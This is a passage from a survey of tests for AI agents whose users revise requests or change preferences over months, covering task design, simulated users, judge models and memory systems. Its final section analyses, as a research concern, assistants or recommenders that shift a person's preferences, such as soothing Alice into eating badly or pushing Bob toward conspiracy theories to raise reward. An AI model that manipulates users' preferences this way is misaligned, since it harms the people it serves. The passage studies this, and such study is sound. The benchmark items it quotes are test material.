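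The timing of a revision matters, because changing a request before a search is different from changing it afterwards. An earlier test, InterruptBench, sends the revision after a fixed share, normally 60%, of the steps the agent took in a first run. DynaRev instead sends it when the agent reaches a stage that any successful attempt must reach, such as having seen the first search results. A language model judges when the agent has reached that stage. If the agent tries to finish before then, the user sends the next revision anyway.

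Zhang, Zhou and colleagues measured where the first of these stages fell in each agent's run on a sample of tasks. On average it came 57% of the way through, close to InterruptBench's figure. But on half of the tasks, the earliest and latest agents reached it at least 36 percentage points apart. An interruption at a fixed percentage of the run can therefore come before one agent has searched and when another is about to answer.

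| Agent | Requirements met | Tasks with all requirements met | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.735 | 42.5% | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.698 | 43.1% | 43.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.681 | 36.5% | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.604 | 39.2% | 50.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.598 | 28.2% | 24.9 |

Conditional revisions were not consistently the hardest. On DynaRev's shorter tasks, Gemini met 90% of the requirements when the revision was conditional, 80% when the user only added requirements and 76% when the user replaced one. On the longer tasks, conditional revisions produced the lowest score for three of the five agents, but that group has only 12 tasks.

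### Failures cluster by task

DeepSeek met all the requirements in 43.1% of tasks. If it had met each requirement independently with probability 0.698, it would have met all of them in only about 0.698⁷, or 8%, of tasks, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. The full distribution confirms this, with DeepSeek meeting fewer than a tenth of the requirements in 18% of tasks.

Tasks differ in length and difficulty, which explains some of this clustering. Repeating the calculation for each combination of task set and revision type, using that group's averages, raises the prediction from 8% to about 19%, which still leaves most of the clustering unexplained. Part of the rest probably comes from failures that affect a whole task, such as a website the agent can't navigate. DynaRev also counts every requirement in an undelivered revision as unmet, so an agent that gets stuck early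 and uses up its 100 steps fails every requirement in the later revisions.

Clustering also explains why Qwen met fewer requirements than Claude but completed more tasks. Qwen's results were more extreme, and it achieved almost nothing in 31% of tasks, compared with 19% for Claude. On this evidence, a user who needs every requirement met would prefer Qwen, while one who can use a partial result would prefer Claude.

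### A good first response is not enough

DynaRev also measures how agents react immediately after each revision. A language model judges whether up to three of the agent's next actions fit the new request. The final check tests whether the agent met the requirements in that revision.

| Agent | Suitable first responses | Requirements met after a suitable response | Requirements met after an unsuitable response |
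|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 69.4% | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.8% | 68.3% | 64.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.3% | 67.7% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 68.4% | 60.9% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.8% | 58.7% | 46.5% |

A suitable response made success only slightly more likely, except for GPT. One reason is that an agent usually has more to do after three actions. When the traveller asks for nonstop flights, an agent can respond well by selecting the "nonstop" filter. It may then change the date, fail to notice that the website has cleared the filter, and choose a flight with one stop.

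An agent can also recover after an unsuitable first response. It might finish comparing hotels before it returns to the flight, which would look like ignoring the revision. By a rough calculation, about a third of the requirements that DeepSeek met came from revisions to which its first response was unsuitable. Mistakes by the judging model would further weaken the relationship between the two measures, because both depend on that model.

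*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar gap between responding to a new goal and achieving it. It tested customer-service agents with users who move through a series of goals, for example from viewing transactions to disputing one. An agent counts as having "recovered" from a change if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the user to a human. On new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2%, but Claude had the higher task score, 69.9% against 59.5%. These models are old now, but the result still matters for designing tests, because an agent can get a high recovery rate by acknowledging new goals without achieving them.

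AgentChangeBench also counts redundant calls to software tools, which a test that checks only the final result would miss. In new retail tasks, it classed 89% of GPT-4o's calls as redundant, mostly because they looked up the same information again.

### What InterruptBench measures

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, which is built from 165 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. Rules check the final answer, the page or the state of the site, so grading doesn't depend on a model's judgement. The main measure is the share of tasks an agent completes within a given number of actions after an interruption. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of tasks within ten actions and 55% within 30, so when it adapted, it usually did so quickly.

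Revisions are harder on a website than in a conversation because the agent must also update the page. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then changes the starting point to a museum called Randyland. The agent acknowledges the change but leaves the old starting point on the map, and reports the times for that route.

InterruptBench compares agents that receive a revision with agents that never receive it but have to satisfy it anyway. Opus completed 5% of the tasks when it received none of the three messages it needed, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with all three. This shows that agents do better when they have the information they need, not that interruptions help. InterruptBench doesn't measure how much worse agents do when a request is revised partway through than when it is complete from the start.

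Zou and colleagues also report that the strongest models succeed more often when interrupted late in a task, and weaker models when interrupted early. Opus succeeded 47% of the time when interrupted a fifth of the way through and 57% when interrupted four fifths of the way through. The evidence for weaker models is unreliable because the published results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on every website for three of the four interruption times, which is almost certainly a copying error.

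### Adding, revising and switching

DynaRev includes a comparison that seems to contradict IntentFlux's suggestion that revisions do great damage. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran 30 tasks in which the user only adds requirements, both with everything stated at the start and with requirements arriving in stages. Across the five agents, staged delivery improved the result in 48 of 150 cases, worsened it in 42 and made no difference in 60. With staged delivery, the average share of requirements met rose by about 0.01, and agents took about six more steps.

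The two results are compatible because they concern different changes. When a user only adds requirements, the earlier ones still apply, so the agent is right to remember everything. In IntentFlux, an agent that remembers everything also has to work out what no longer applies. DynaRev has no comparison of this kind for its tasks with replaced requirements, so it can't show how much replacement lowers performance.

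The effect of staged delivery also depends on the agent. GPT and Qwen did better with it on both sets of tasks, and Claude did worse on both. Receiving a request in stages can lead an agent through a website in a sensible order, but it can also force the agent to repeat work until it runs out of steps.

A third study, *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), separates the kinds of change more clearly. It also builds conversations that end at an existing task and keeps that task's grader. The user can reveal a detail, revise one, or switch to a related task that shares some details with the last one. Most of the user's messages come from fixed templates, such as "Wait, I need to correct that". The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT 5.5 solved when each kind of change happened twice.

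| Conversation | Mathematics | Database queries | Web research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Details revealed gradually | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Details revised | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Two clearly announced revisions lowered scores by at most four percentage points. Switching tasks lowered them much more in mathematics and database queries, and revealing details gradually lowered them most in web research. The web research result may be partly chance, since there were only 100 research tasks and the model scored higher when all three kinds of change occurred.

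These losses are far smaller than those in IntentFlux, and the number of revisions doesn't explain the difference. Both tests use the same collection of school mathematics problems. In IntentFlux's easy conversations, which contain fewer than two outdated items on average, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved six fewer of 21 problems than when it received them directly. In the study by Tack and colleagues, two revisions reduced the number of problems GPT 5.5 solved by four out of 200. The two tests differ in both the models and the conversations. IntentFlux's conversations are longer, combine revisions with gradual disclosure and include withdrawn requirements. A language model also writes the user's messages in IntentFlux, whereas the other study announces each correction with a stock phrase.

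Together, the studies suggest that a current model can usually handle a clear correction such as "make it Boston, not Baltimore", but has more difficulty when it must piece together a request from many messages, only some of which still apply. Tack and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current goal after each turn. It was right 96% of the time with two revised details, but only 82% of the time with two switches of task.

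Tack and colleagues also tested the effect of conversation length. GPT 5.1 solved 87.0% of mathematics problems in four-turn conversations. It solved 87.5% when three added turns repeated earlier information, but 82.0% when they made further changes. Reminding a model of the exact current goal helped but didn't fully solve the problem, as Zhang, Cao and colleagues also found. When the task switched during database queries, such a reminder raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the task was given in a single message.

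Their programming results need careful interpretation because some reflect the limit on tool calls. GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero in the full conversations, at least in GPT 5.1's case because it used up its 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching through code. Tack and colleagues doubled the limit for two other models that often reached it, and these scored 72% and 76%.

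Models can learn to do better at this. After fewer than 50 steps of reinforcement learning on the mathematics conversations, a small model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 64% to 76% on those conversations and from 94% to 95% on single messages.

### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

Hiring people to revise their requests thousands of times would be expensive, and no two people would do it the same way. All these tests therefore use scripts or a *user simulator*, a program that plays the human. If the simulator behaves unlike a real user, an agent's score may be a poor guide to its performance in practice.

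*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks, and 31 language models played the same part with the same agent. On a scale from 0 to 100 for similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. The simulators were too cooperative, gave most of their information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier, so agents succeeded more often than they did with people. The simulators also rated the agents too generously. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

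Measured success rates were affected less than these differences in behaviour might suggest. Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rate with simulated and real users in each group. When GPT-4o simulated the user, the average gap was 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. With one model trained to sound human, the gap was 22 points.

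*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the user simulator changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points on τ-bench's retail tasks. Compared with real users, simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately hard ones. A difference of a few points between agents in such tests therefore deserves little weight unless it persists with another simulator.

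Simulators may be more useful for ranking agents than for predicting how often they succeed. *MirrorBench* (2026) reports that an earlier study, SimulatorArena, found a strong correlation between rankings based on simulated users and human rankings, though only for mathematics tutoring and document writing. But *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated user gave one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, and none of four existing methods for checking simulators detected it. Judging a simulator by how well agents do with it is also risky, since *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports that the most common simulator failure hardly affects the agent's score.

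None of these studies covered users who change their minds. The simulator has much less freedom in tests of revision than in τ-bench, because the researchers decide in advance what the user will change. This makes its mistakes easier to find. Zhang, Cao and colleagues checked 100 of the simulator's messages and found that 96% expressed the planned change correctly. In a separate check, the conversation led to the intended final request in 95% of the 125 tasks. If the hardest conversations are equally sound, faulty ones account for only about five of the 34 to 45 points that models lost.

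A bigger concern is that the scripts may not resemble what people do. The researchers created the revisions by altering finished tasks, not by recording people who changed their minds. Real users may hint at a change, forget what they said earlier or want two things that conflict, so in this respect the tests are probably too easy. But few people are likely to introduce and withdraw as many requirements as the simulated user in a 37-turn IntentFlux conversation. The drop in performance there shows how models behave under stress, but it doesn't estimate how often they fail ordinary users.

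### Models as judges

IntentFlux, InterruptBench and the study by Tack and colleagues mostly use programs to grade answers. DynaRev can't, because its tasks are on live websites where prices and products change. It uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to help build the tasks, decide when to send revisions, and check the results. That model is also one of the five agents tested, and it has the highest rate of complete success. It leads Gemini by only one task out of 181, so even a slight bias in its favour could have decided the order.

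Two people checked the timing of DynaRev's revisions in 30 cases. One judged it right in 90% of them and the other in 77%. This check didn't cover the more important judgement of whether the agent met each requirement.

Small errors in that judgement matter most for complete success. Suppose an agent meets all seven requirements and the judge assesses each one correctly 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the judge records a complete success only 81% of the time. When an agent has failed several requirements, the judge will rarely record a complete success by mistake, because it would have to miss every failure. The true rates of complete success in DynaRev could therefore be somewhat higher than the published rates.

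How much to trust a model's verdict also depends on what the model is judging. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models rate the quality of an agent's interaction with a user, such as whether the agent took the initiative at the right time. The models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.52 to 0.78. Checking whether a flight is nonstop should be much easier if the agent's record of the pages it visited shows the answer. If the record doesn't show it, DynaRev counts the requirement as unmet, even when the agent chose the right flight.

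## Testing assistants whose user changes over months

People's preferences often change over months without their saying so, and real conversations don't record when this happened. To test whether an assistant keeps up with these changes, researchers simulate users so that they can decide what each user prefers at every point.

HorizonBench, which Li and colleagues revised in November 2026, has 360 simulated users. A program keeps a set of linked preferences for each user, and a language model writes six months of conversations that fit them. An average history has about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens. Sometimes the user goes through a life event, such as a change of career. Each event has a 15% chance of changing a group of these preferences, a rate based on the team's survey of real people. The user mentions the event in a conversation but doesn't state the new preferences, although later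 conversations may express them.

In one example, Mei Ling Chen runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she tells the assistant that she likes stories and imagery when she needs support. A fire at the restaurant and other events follow, and by December she prefers step-by-step plans. She then asks for "a confidence jolt" before a radio debate. The model being tested must choose from five replies: a story, a three-step plan, a series of questions, some quick tips and an expression of sympathy. The plan is correct, and the story matches her old preference.

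Li and colleagues wanted questions that a model couldn't answer without the history, so they tested candidate questions on five models that had not seen the full history and kept only those that all five got wrong. This left 4,245 of 45,006 questions, of which 2,484 concern a changed preference and 1,761 an unchanged one. The best of the 25 models in the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing.

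### How the filter lowers the scores

If the five filtering models had guessed independently, all five would have missed about a third of the questions (0.8⁵). All five missed only 9.4%, so the correct reply must usually seem suitable even without information about the user. The filter keeps the exceptions, so a model that picks whatever reply seems generally suitable will do worse on the remaining questions than one that guesses at random.

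When Li and colleagues required only three of the five models to be wrong, the average score rose by 11.9 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%. The 52.8% therefore measures performance on unusually hard questions and gives little indication of how often an assistant would fail in ordinary use. Comparisons between changed and unchanged preferences are more informative because both groups went through the same filter.

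### Whether models fail to update

Li and colleagues conclude that remembering what a user said and knowing what the user wants now are separate abilities, and that current models lack the second. Their main comparison only weakly supports this. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by an average of just 2.7 points (95% interval 1.1 to 4.2). Models also missed about 72% of the questions on unchanged preferences, so most of their errors have a cause other than the change. Low scores can't fully explain the small gap, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored 54.8% on unchanged preferences and 51.3% on changed ones, a gap of only 3.5 points.

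The old preference accounted for 29.2% of wrong answers, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. The same share would result if about 6% of errors came from sticking to the old preference and the rest were spread evenly. The share was 38.2% in conversations written by OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% and 24.6% in those written by the other two models.

Some wrong replies are more plausible than others, so instead of assuming that errors would be spread evenly among them, it would be better to measure how often models choose the old preference when they haven't seen the history.

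Other versions of the test give stronger evidence of a failure to update. Replies that matched the old preference made up 54.3% of errors with the looser filter, and 58.8% when users expressed their preferences only through passing remarks. But the gap in accuracy stayed small, at 2.5 and 3.6 points. One explanation is that models mostly choose the old preference when they would have answered wrongly anyway, because they remember that the user once liked stories and so choose the story over other wrong replies.

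### What happens when the user states the change

Li and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that gives better evidence. They tested two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences, giving them only the relevant conversations: those that expressed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference. In another version, they added a sentence in which the user states the new preference.

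| What the model reads | GPT-6 Astra, correct | GPT-6 Astra, old preference | Gemini 4 Argon, correct | Gemini 4 Argon, old preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations and a stated change | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Giving the models the right conversations didn't help, so finding them was probably not the main difficulty. Stating the change raised GPT's score by 22 points (interval 14.5 to 29.5) and Gemini's by 11 (interval 3 to 19). The old preference accounted for 41% to 56% of the errors in every row, far more than an even share.

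The result is convincing for GPT but less so for Gemini. As a control, Li and colleagues replaced the added sentence with one about clearing out an email inbox. The email sentence didn't change GPT's score, but it raised Gemini's by 4.6 points. A paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it raised Gemini's score by 6.7 points, only about two more than the email sentence did. The paraphrase raised GPT's score by 16.9 points, so GPT wasn't just matching words in the statement to words in the reply.

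GPT got 51% of the questions wrong even when the user stated the change, so failing to infer the change explains only part of its difficulty. It may sometimes have identified the new preference but not the reply that fitted it, and some of the questions may not have a clear answer.

### Whether the questions have a right answer

A life event doesn't logically determine what someone will want afterwards. A woman whose restaurant has burned down might want practical plans, or she might want comforting stories more than ever. In HorizonBench, the same language model generates both the event and the new preference, so the answer counted as correct could be arbitrary.

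Li and colleagues checked this on 60 questions. Three people read the user's profile, the old preference and what the user said about the event, then chose which of five values described the user afterwards. A majority picked the designated value for 86.7% of the questions, and all three picked it for 70%. The majority figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points because the sample is small, but the designated values are clearly not arbitrary.

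These people had an easier task than the test itself, so the 86.7% is not a human score on the test. They didn't have to find the event among thousands of messages, and seeing it beside the old preference suggested that something had changed. They also chose between short descriptions rather than full replies. When GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read single replies and named the preference each one expressed, they agreed with the designated label about 82% of the time. A model can therefore infer the new preference correctly and still pick the wrong reply.

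On the 42 questions where all three people agreed, the 25 older models averaged 29.9% and GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3%, but Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2% from the full history. When Gemini was given the relevant conversations and the change was stated, it scored 83.3%, only three more questions. Li and colleagues' conclusion therefore fits GPT-6 Astra and most of the older models, but Gemini 4 Argon can infer most changes that are clear to people.

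### Why a search misses the decisive conversation

Many assistants search a user's history for passages that resemble the current request and put only those in the prompt. Li and colleagues tried this by giving models the ten most relevant turns. One search method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the request and gives rare words more weight. Others convert the passages and the request into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compare the lists.

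All the methods lowered accuracy. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.1% with the full history to 42.2% with BM25 and about 40% with the meaning-based methods. Across the models in this experiment, the share of errors that reflected the old preference rose from about 30% to between 37% and 47%.

When Mei Ling Chen asks for encouragement before a debate, the closest matches are her earlier requests for encouragement, including the one where she asked for stories. The conversation about the fire has little in common with her request. BM25 found the life-event conversation for 18.5% of questions, slightly less than the 22.1% expected from picking turns at random. An assistant could fail the Boston traveller in the same way, because a search for "flight to Boston" would find the old rule about overnight flights but miss the conversation about a new job with early meetings.

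Li and colleagues argue that no selection from the history can solve this, because the history only implies the change. Their experiment doesn't establish that, since ten turns out of about 4,300 is a very small selection. An assistant could also find the stored preference first and then search for later events that might affect it. But the experiment with the relevant conversations suggests that even a perfect search would do no better than the full history, because the model would still have to work out what the event implied.

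Writing notes in advance didn't help either. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read the relevant conversations and wrote up to 400 words of notes, with instructions to record any changes. When they then answered from the notes, GPT's score fell from 27.0% to 21.5% and Gemini's from 58.0% to 42.0%. The models wrote the notes without being told which preference the question would concern, so they may have left out details they needed.

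### Noticing that a memory no longer holds

HorizonBench requires a model to guess a new preference. A simpler task is to notice that an old memory has become unreliable. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested this with 400 scenarios in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In one, a user cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. Chao and colleagues ask three questions about each scenario:

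- A direct question asks whether the old information still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A misleading question assumes that it does, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
- A practical question mentions neither fact but depends on the new one, such as a request for a commuting plan for the week.

In some scenarios, the new information is about the same fact as the old, as when someone who lives in Seattle sets up utilities in a Portland apartment. In others, a change in one part of life affects another, as with the broken leg. Each score below is an average across the two types.

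| System | Direct | Misleading | Practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% |

Models had more difficulty with the indirect effects of a change. On direct questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92% when the fact being asked about had itself changed and 69% when it was affected by a change in another part of the user's life. Models also often identified outdated information when asked about it, but didn't take this into account when answering a practical request.

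The misleading questions are harder to interpret. A request that describes the user as riding every day is new evidence, and could mean that the leg has healed. The best reply would probably mention the injury and ask whether it has healed. A model that just writes the plan ignores a possible problem, but this failure may come more from a tendency to accept what a request assumes than from how the model updates memories.

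Every scenario in STALE also contains a conflict, so the test has no cases in which the old information still holds. It therefore doesn't penalise an assistant that abandons memories too readily. HorizonBench checks for this by including preferences that don't change.

### Outdated and current memories side by side

LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that store facts about a user and retrieve them later. LightMem's records show that it retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but still got 56.1% of those questions wrong. It retrieved the new evidence equally often for the misleading questions, but got 99% of them wrong. It usually retrieved the old evidence too, and ranked it first for 88.2% of direct questions.

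The mistake began when LightMem stored the new information. In 60.5% of cases, the old memory was among the three entries it retrieved for comparison, but it classified only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update. Both versions therefore stayed in the store as if equally current.

LightMem retrieved the new evidence far more often than BM25 retrieved the life event in HorizonBench. The tests differ in several ways that could explain this. LightMem retrieved 20 entries, and Chao and colleagues filled the histories with conversations from another dataset, leaving out any that might be relevant to the fact being tested.

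Chao and colleagues designed CUPMem to settle conflicts when new information arrives. It looks for stored facts that the information might affect, including facts about other areas of life. It then uses a language model to keep, archive or replace each one, or to mark the current situation as unknown. When the user asks a question, CUPMem relies on the active facts and doesn't accept a premise that depends on an archived one.

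With the same small model, this raised the average score over all three kinds of question from 8.7% to 68.0%. But the score on the practical questions, which are closest to real use, was only 37.5%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 63% without any memory system. Some of CUPMem's success on the other questions may come from a general tendency to treat old memories as outdated, which STALE can't detect. CUPMem also depends on a predefined list of life areas, though Chao and colleagues fixed this list before the evaluation and didn't take it from the test's topics.

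A broken leg is temporary, and someone who can't cycle this month may still prefer cycling. CUPMem archives old facts instead of deleting them, so it could restore them later. STALE doesn't test this, because each scenario contains only one change.

### Preferences that change several times

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes PersonaMem-Evo, a test in which users' preferences change repeatedly. In one sequence, a user likes intense hikes, avoids hiking after an injury, and takes up light trail walks after recovering. The test has ten simulated users, whose histories average about 175,000 tokens, and 505 questions with four options each. To answer, a model may have to apply a preference in a new setting, combine several preferences, choose between conflicting ones or predict where a series of changes is heading. Xu and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer from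 the user's profile or without any context.

They tested eight models with a memory system called A-Mem, then added their own method, EvoMem. Whenever A-Mem revises a memory, EvoMem records the old version, the new version, the reason for the change and the evidence. The agent can retrieve these records along with its current memory. Average accuracy rose from 47.3% to 49.0%, though one model got worse. The gain of 1.7 points is about nine questions out of 505, and there were only ten users, so it could easily be due to chance.

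For one set of results, Xu and colleagues checked whether the memory contained all the evidence needed to answer each question.

| Question | All evidence stored | Correct | Correct with EvoMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer one preference | 74.4% | 46.2% | 44.4% |
| Combine several preferences | 56.0% | 38.8% | 44.0% |
| Choose between conflicting preferences | 66.7% | 29.5% | 28.6% |
| Follow a series of changes | 92.2% | 46.6% | 51.7% |

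For questions about a series of changes, A-Mem had stored all the evidence 92.2% of the time, but the agent answered only 46.6% correctly. The agent therefore failed on at least 45.6% of these questions (92.2 minus 46.6) with all the evidence in memory, so storing more would not have helped much. It may have failed to retrieve the evidence, or retrieved it and drawn the wrong conclusion.

EvoMem's largest gains, 5.2 points each, came on questions that combine preferences and on those that follow a series of changes. One would expect a record of earlier versions to help with both, but each gain amounts to only about six questions.

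The wrong answer options in PersonaMem-Evo include outdated preferences, but Xu and colleagues don't report how often models chose them, so readers can't tell whether an error came from relying on an old preference. They also report the share of sequences in which an agent answered every question correctly, but the 505 questions form 313 sequences, so most sequences contain only one or two questions.

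### Choosing the preference that fits the situation

Other tests cover preferences that depend on the situation. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who emphasises classical methods in papers with Dr. Chen and computational methods in papers with Dr. Park. An assistant that applied the most recent preference to every paper would often be wrong.

CUPID contains 756 histories, each with eight earlier conversations and a new request. In a third of them, the model only has to find a preference that the user has expressed in the same situation before. In another third, the user has the opposite preference in a different situation. In the rest, the user once had the opposite preference in the same situation but has since changed it. The model writes out the preference that applies to the new request. A language model then splits this into separate points and checks how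 many are right and how many are missing, which gives a combined score out of 100.

| History | Average of ten models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference throughout | 42.1 | 58.6 |
| Opposite preference in another situation | 39.9 | 54.1 |
| Preference has changed | 47.4 | 54.5 |
| Only the relevant conversations | 66.6 | 76.3 |

On average, the models did best when the preference had changed. Kim and colleagues trace this to a bias towards recent conversations. After a change, the conversations that express the current preference tend to come last, so a model with this bias appears to update well. The same bias would cause errors if the most recent conversation concerned a different situation. The two strongest models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did better when nothing had changed, so they may have relied less on recency.

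Providing only the relevant conversations raised the average score over all histories by 23 points. Those conversations all expressed the right preference, so this removed both outdated preferences and preferences from other situations, and the gain doesn't show which had caused more trouble. Kim and colleagues also read 50 of the worst answers from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1 had used a preference from an irrelevant situation in 86% of its 50, and Llama 3.1 405B in 40%. Llama's most common mistake was to rely on the new request alone.

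When Kim and colleagues told the models the correct preference, most wrote replies that scored above 9 out of 10 for following it. These models could therefore act on a preference once they had identified it. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may be better at identifying preferences.

*PairPref* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, with 1,227 pairs of situations. In each pair, a user's preference applies in one situation but not the other, for reasons such as who is present, how much time there is or whom the user is helping. For example, a traveller might prefer late flights when alone but not with a small child. The model receives the same request in both situations, in a prompt that also contains the preference and 15 other memories. It succeeds only if it uses the preference where it applies, leaves it out where it doesn't, and gives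 a suitable answer both times.

Situations are scored in pairs because a model that always or never applied the preference would get half of them right individually, but none of the pairs. In about half of the pairs, the situation where the preference applies also contains a distracting but irrelevant detail, which catches models that drop a preference whenever anything unusual comes up.

### Telling the failures apart

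An assistant that recommends the wrong flight may have forgotten what the traveller said, missed a change in their preferences, or used a preference meant for another kind of trip. Each failure needs a different fix, but some tests distinguish these failures better than others.

| Test | Failing to remember | Failing to update | Using a preference in the wrong situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HorizonBench | Partly, by supplying the relevant conversations | Yes, by offering the old preference and by stating the change | No |
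| STALE | Only with records of what the system retrieved | Yes, but not updating too readily | No |
| PersonaMem-Evo | Partly, by checking what the memory contains | Not separately | Not separately |
| CUPID | Partly, by supplying the relevant conversations | Not separately | Partly, through opposite preferences and a reading of the errors |
| PairPref | No, since the prompt contains the preference | No, since the preference stays the same | Yes |

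One question could distinguish all three failures if each wrong answer matched a different one. Suppose a traveller used to take early flights for work, has preferred late ones since changing jobs, and always takes the train when travelling with the children. The assistant has to plan a work trip and can choose a late flight, an early flight, a train or a bus. Choosing the early flight would suggest that the assistant had failed to update, and choosing the train would suggest that it had applied a preference from the wrong situation. Choosing the bus, which the traveller has never preferred, would suggest that it had forgotten or was guessing. Repeating the question with only the relevant conversations, and then with the change in preference stated, would show whether the assistant had trouble finding the evidence or interpreting it.

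All five tests also score a single reply, so an assistant can't ask the user a question and then use the answer, as it could in Liang and colleagues' experiments. When a user mentions a new job, asking whether they still want early flights may be more reliable than inferring the answer.

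## Which of a person's changing preferences an agent should serve

Even an agent that always knows exactly what a person wants may not know which preferences to serve, because its actions can change what the person will want later. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has an accurate record of both instructions. A newer instruction would normally replace an older one, but Alice gave the first to keep the assistant from following requests like the second.

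In another version of the story, the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she ends up eating badly but content. An agent that only tracked her preferences would find nothing wrong, although the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified.

### When the person judging can change

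To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues define a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* (DR-MDP). It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the person's possible preference states, each written θ
- A, the agent's possible actions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to world state s′ and preference state θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each θ

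The agent's actions can change θ as well as s. Each reward function can score any action, including one taken while the person is in a different preference state. Alice can therefore have a view today about what the assistant should do for her next year, when her preferences may be different.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ. The problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. Someone then has to decide which θ to use when judging policies.

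In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state.

| Bob's state | Reward for showing conspiracies | Reward for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Bob starts in his natural state. Over three steps, the two simplest policies earn the following totals.

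| Policy | Judged by natural Bob | Judged by conspiracy-theorist Bob | Judged by Bob as he is at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always show conspiracies | −300 | 300 | 100 |

If the agent adds up each moment's reward, as in the last column, changing Bob is optimal over three or more steps. He hates the first step, which has a reward of −100, but enjoys each later one. Over two steps the gain only cancels the loss, so influencing him totals 0, while doing nothing totals 20. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

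This is an *influence incentive*. Carroll and colleagues say a policy influences the person's reward if it makes the probabilities of the sequences of θ differ from what they would be under a policy that always does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy influences the reward in this way. The definition doesn't require intent, and it includes good influence. It depends on what "doing nothing" means, which is often unclear. For a social media feed, it could mean showing posts in chronological order, showing random posts or having no feed.

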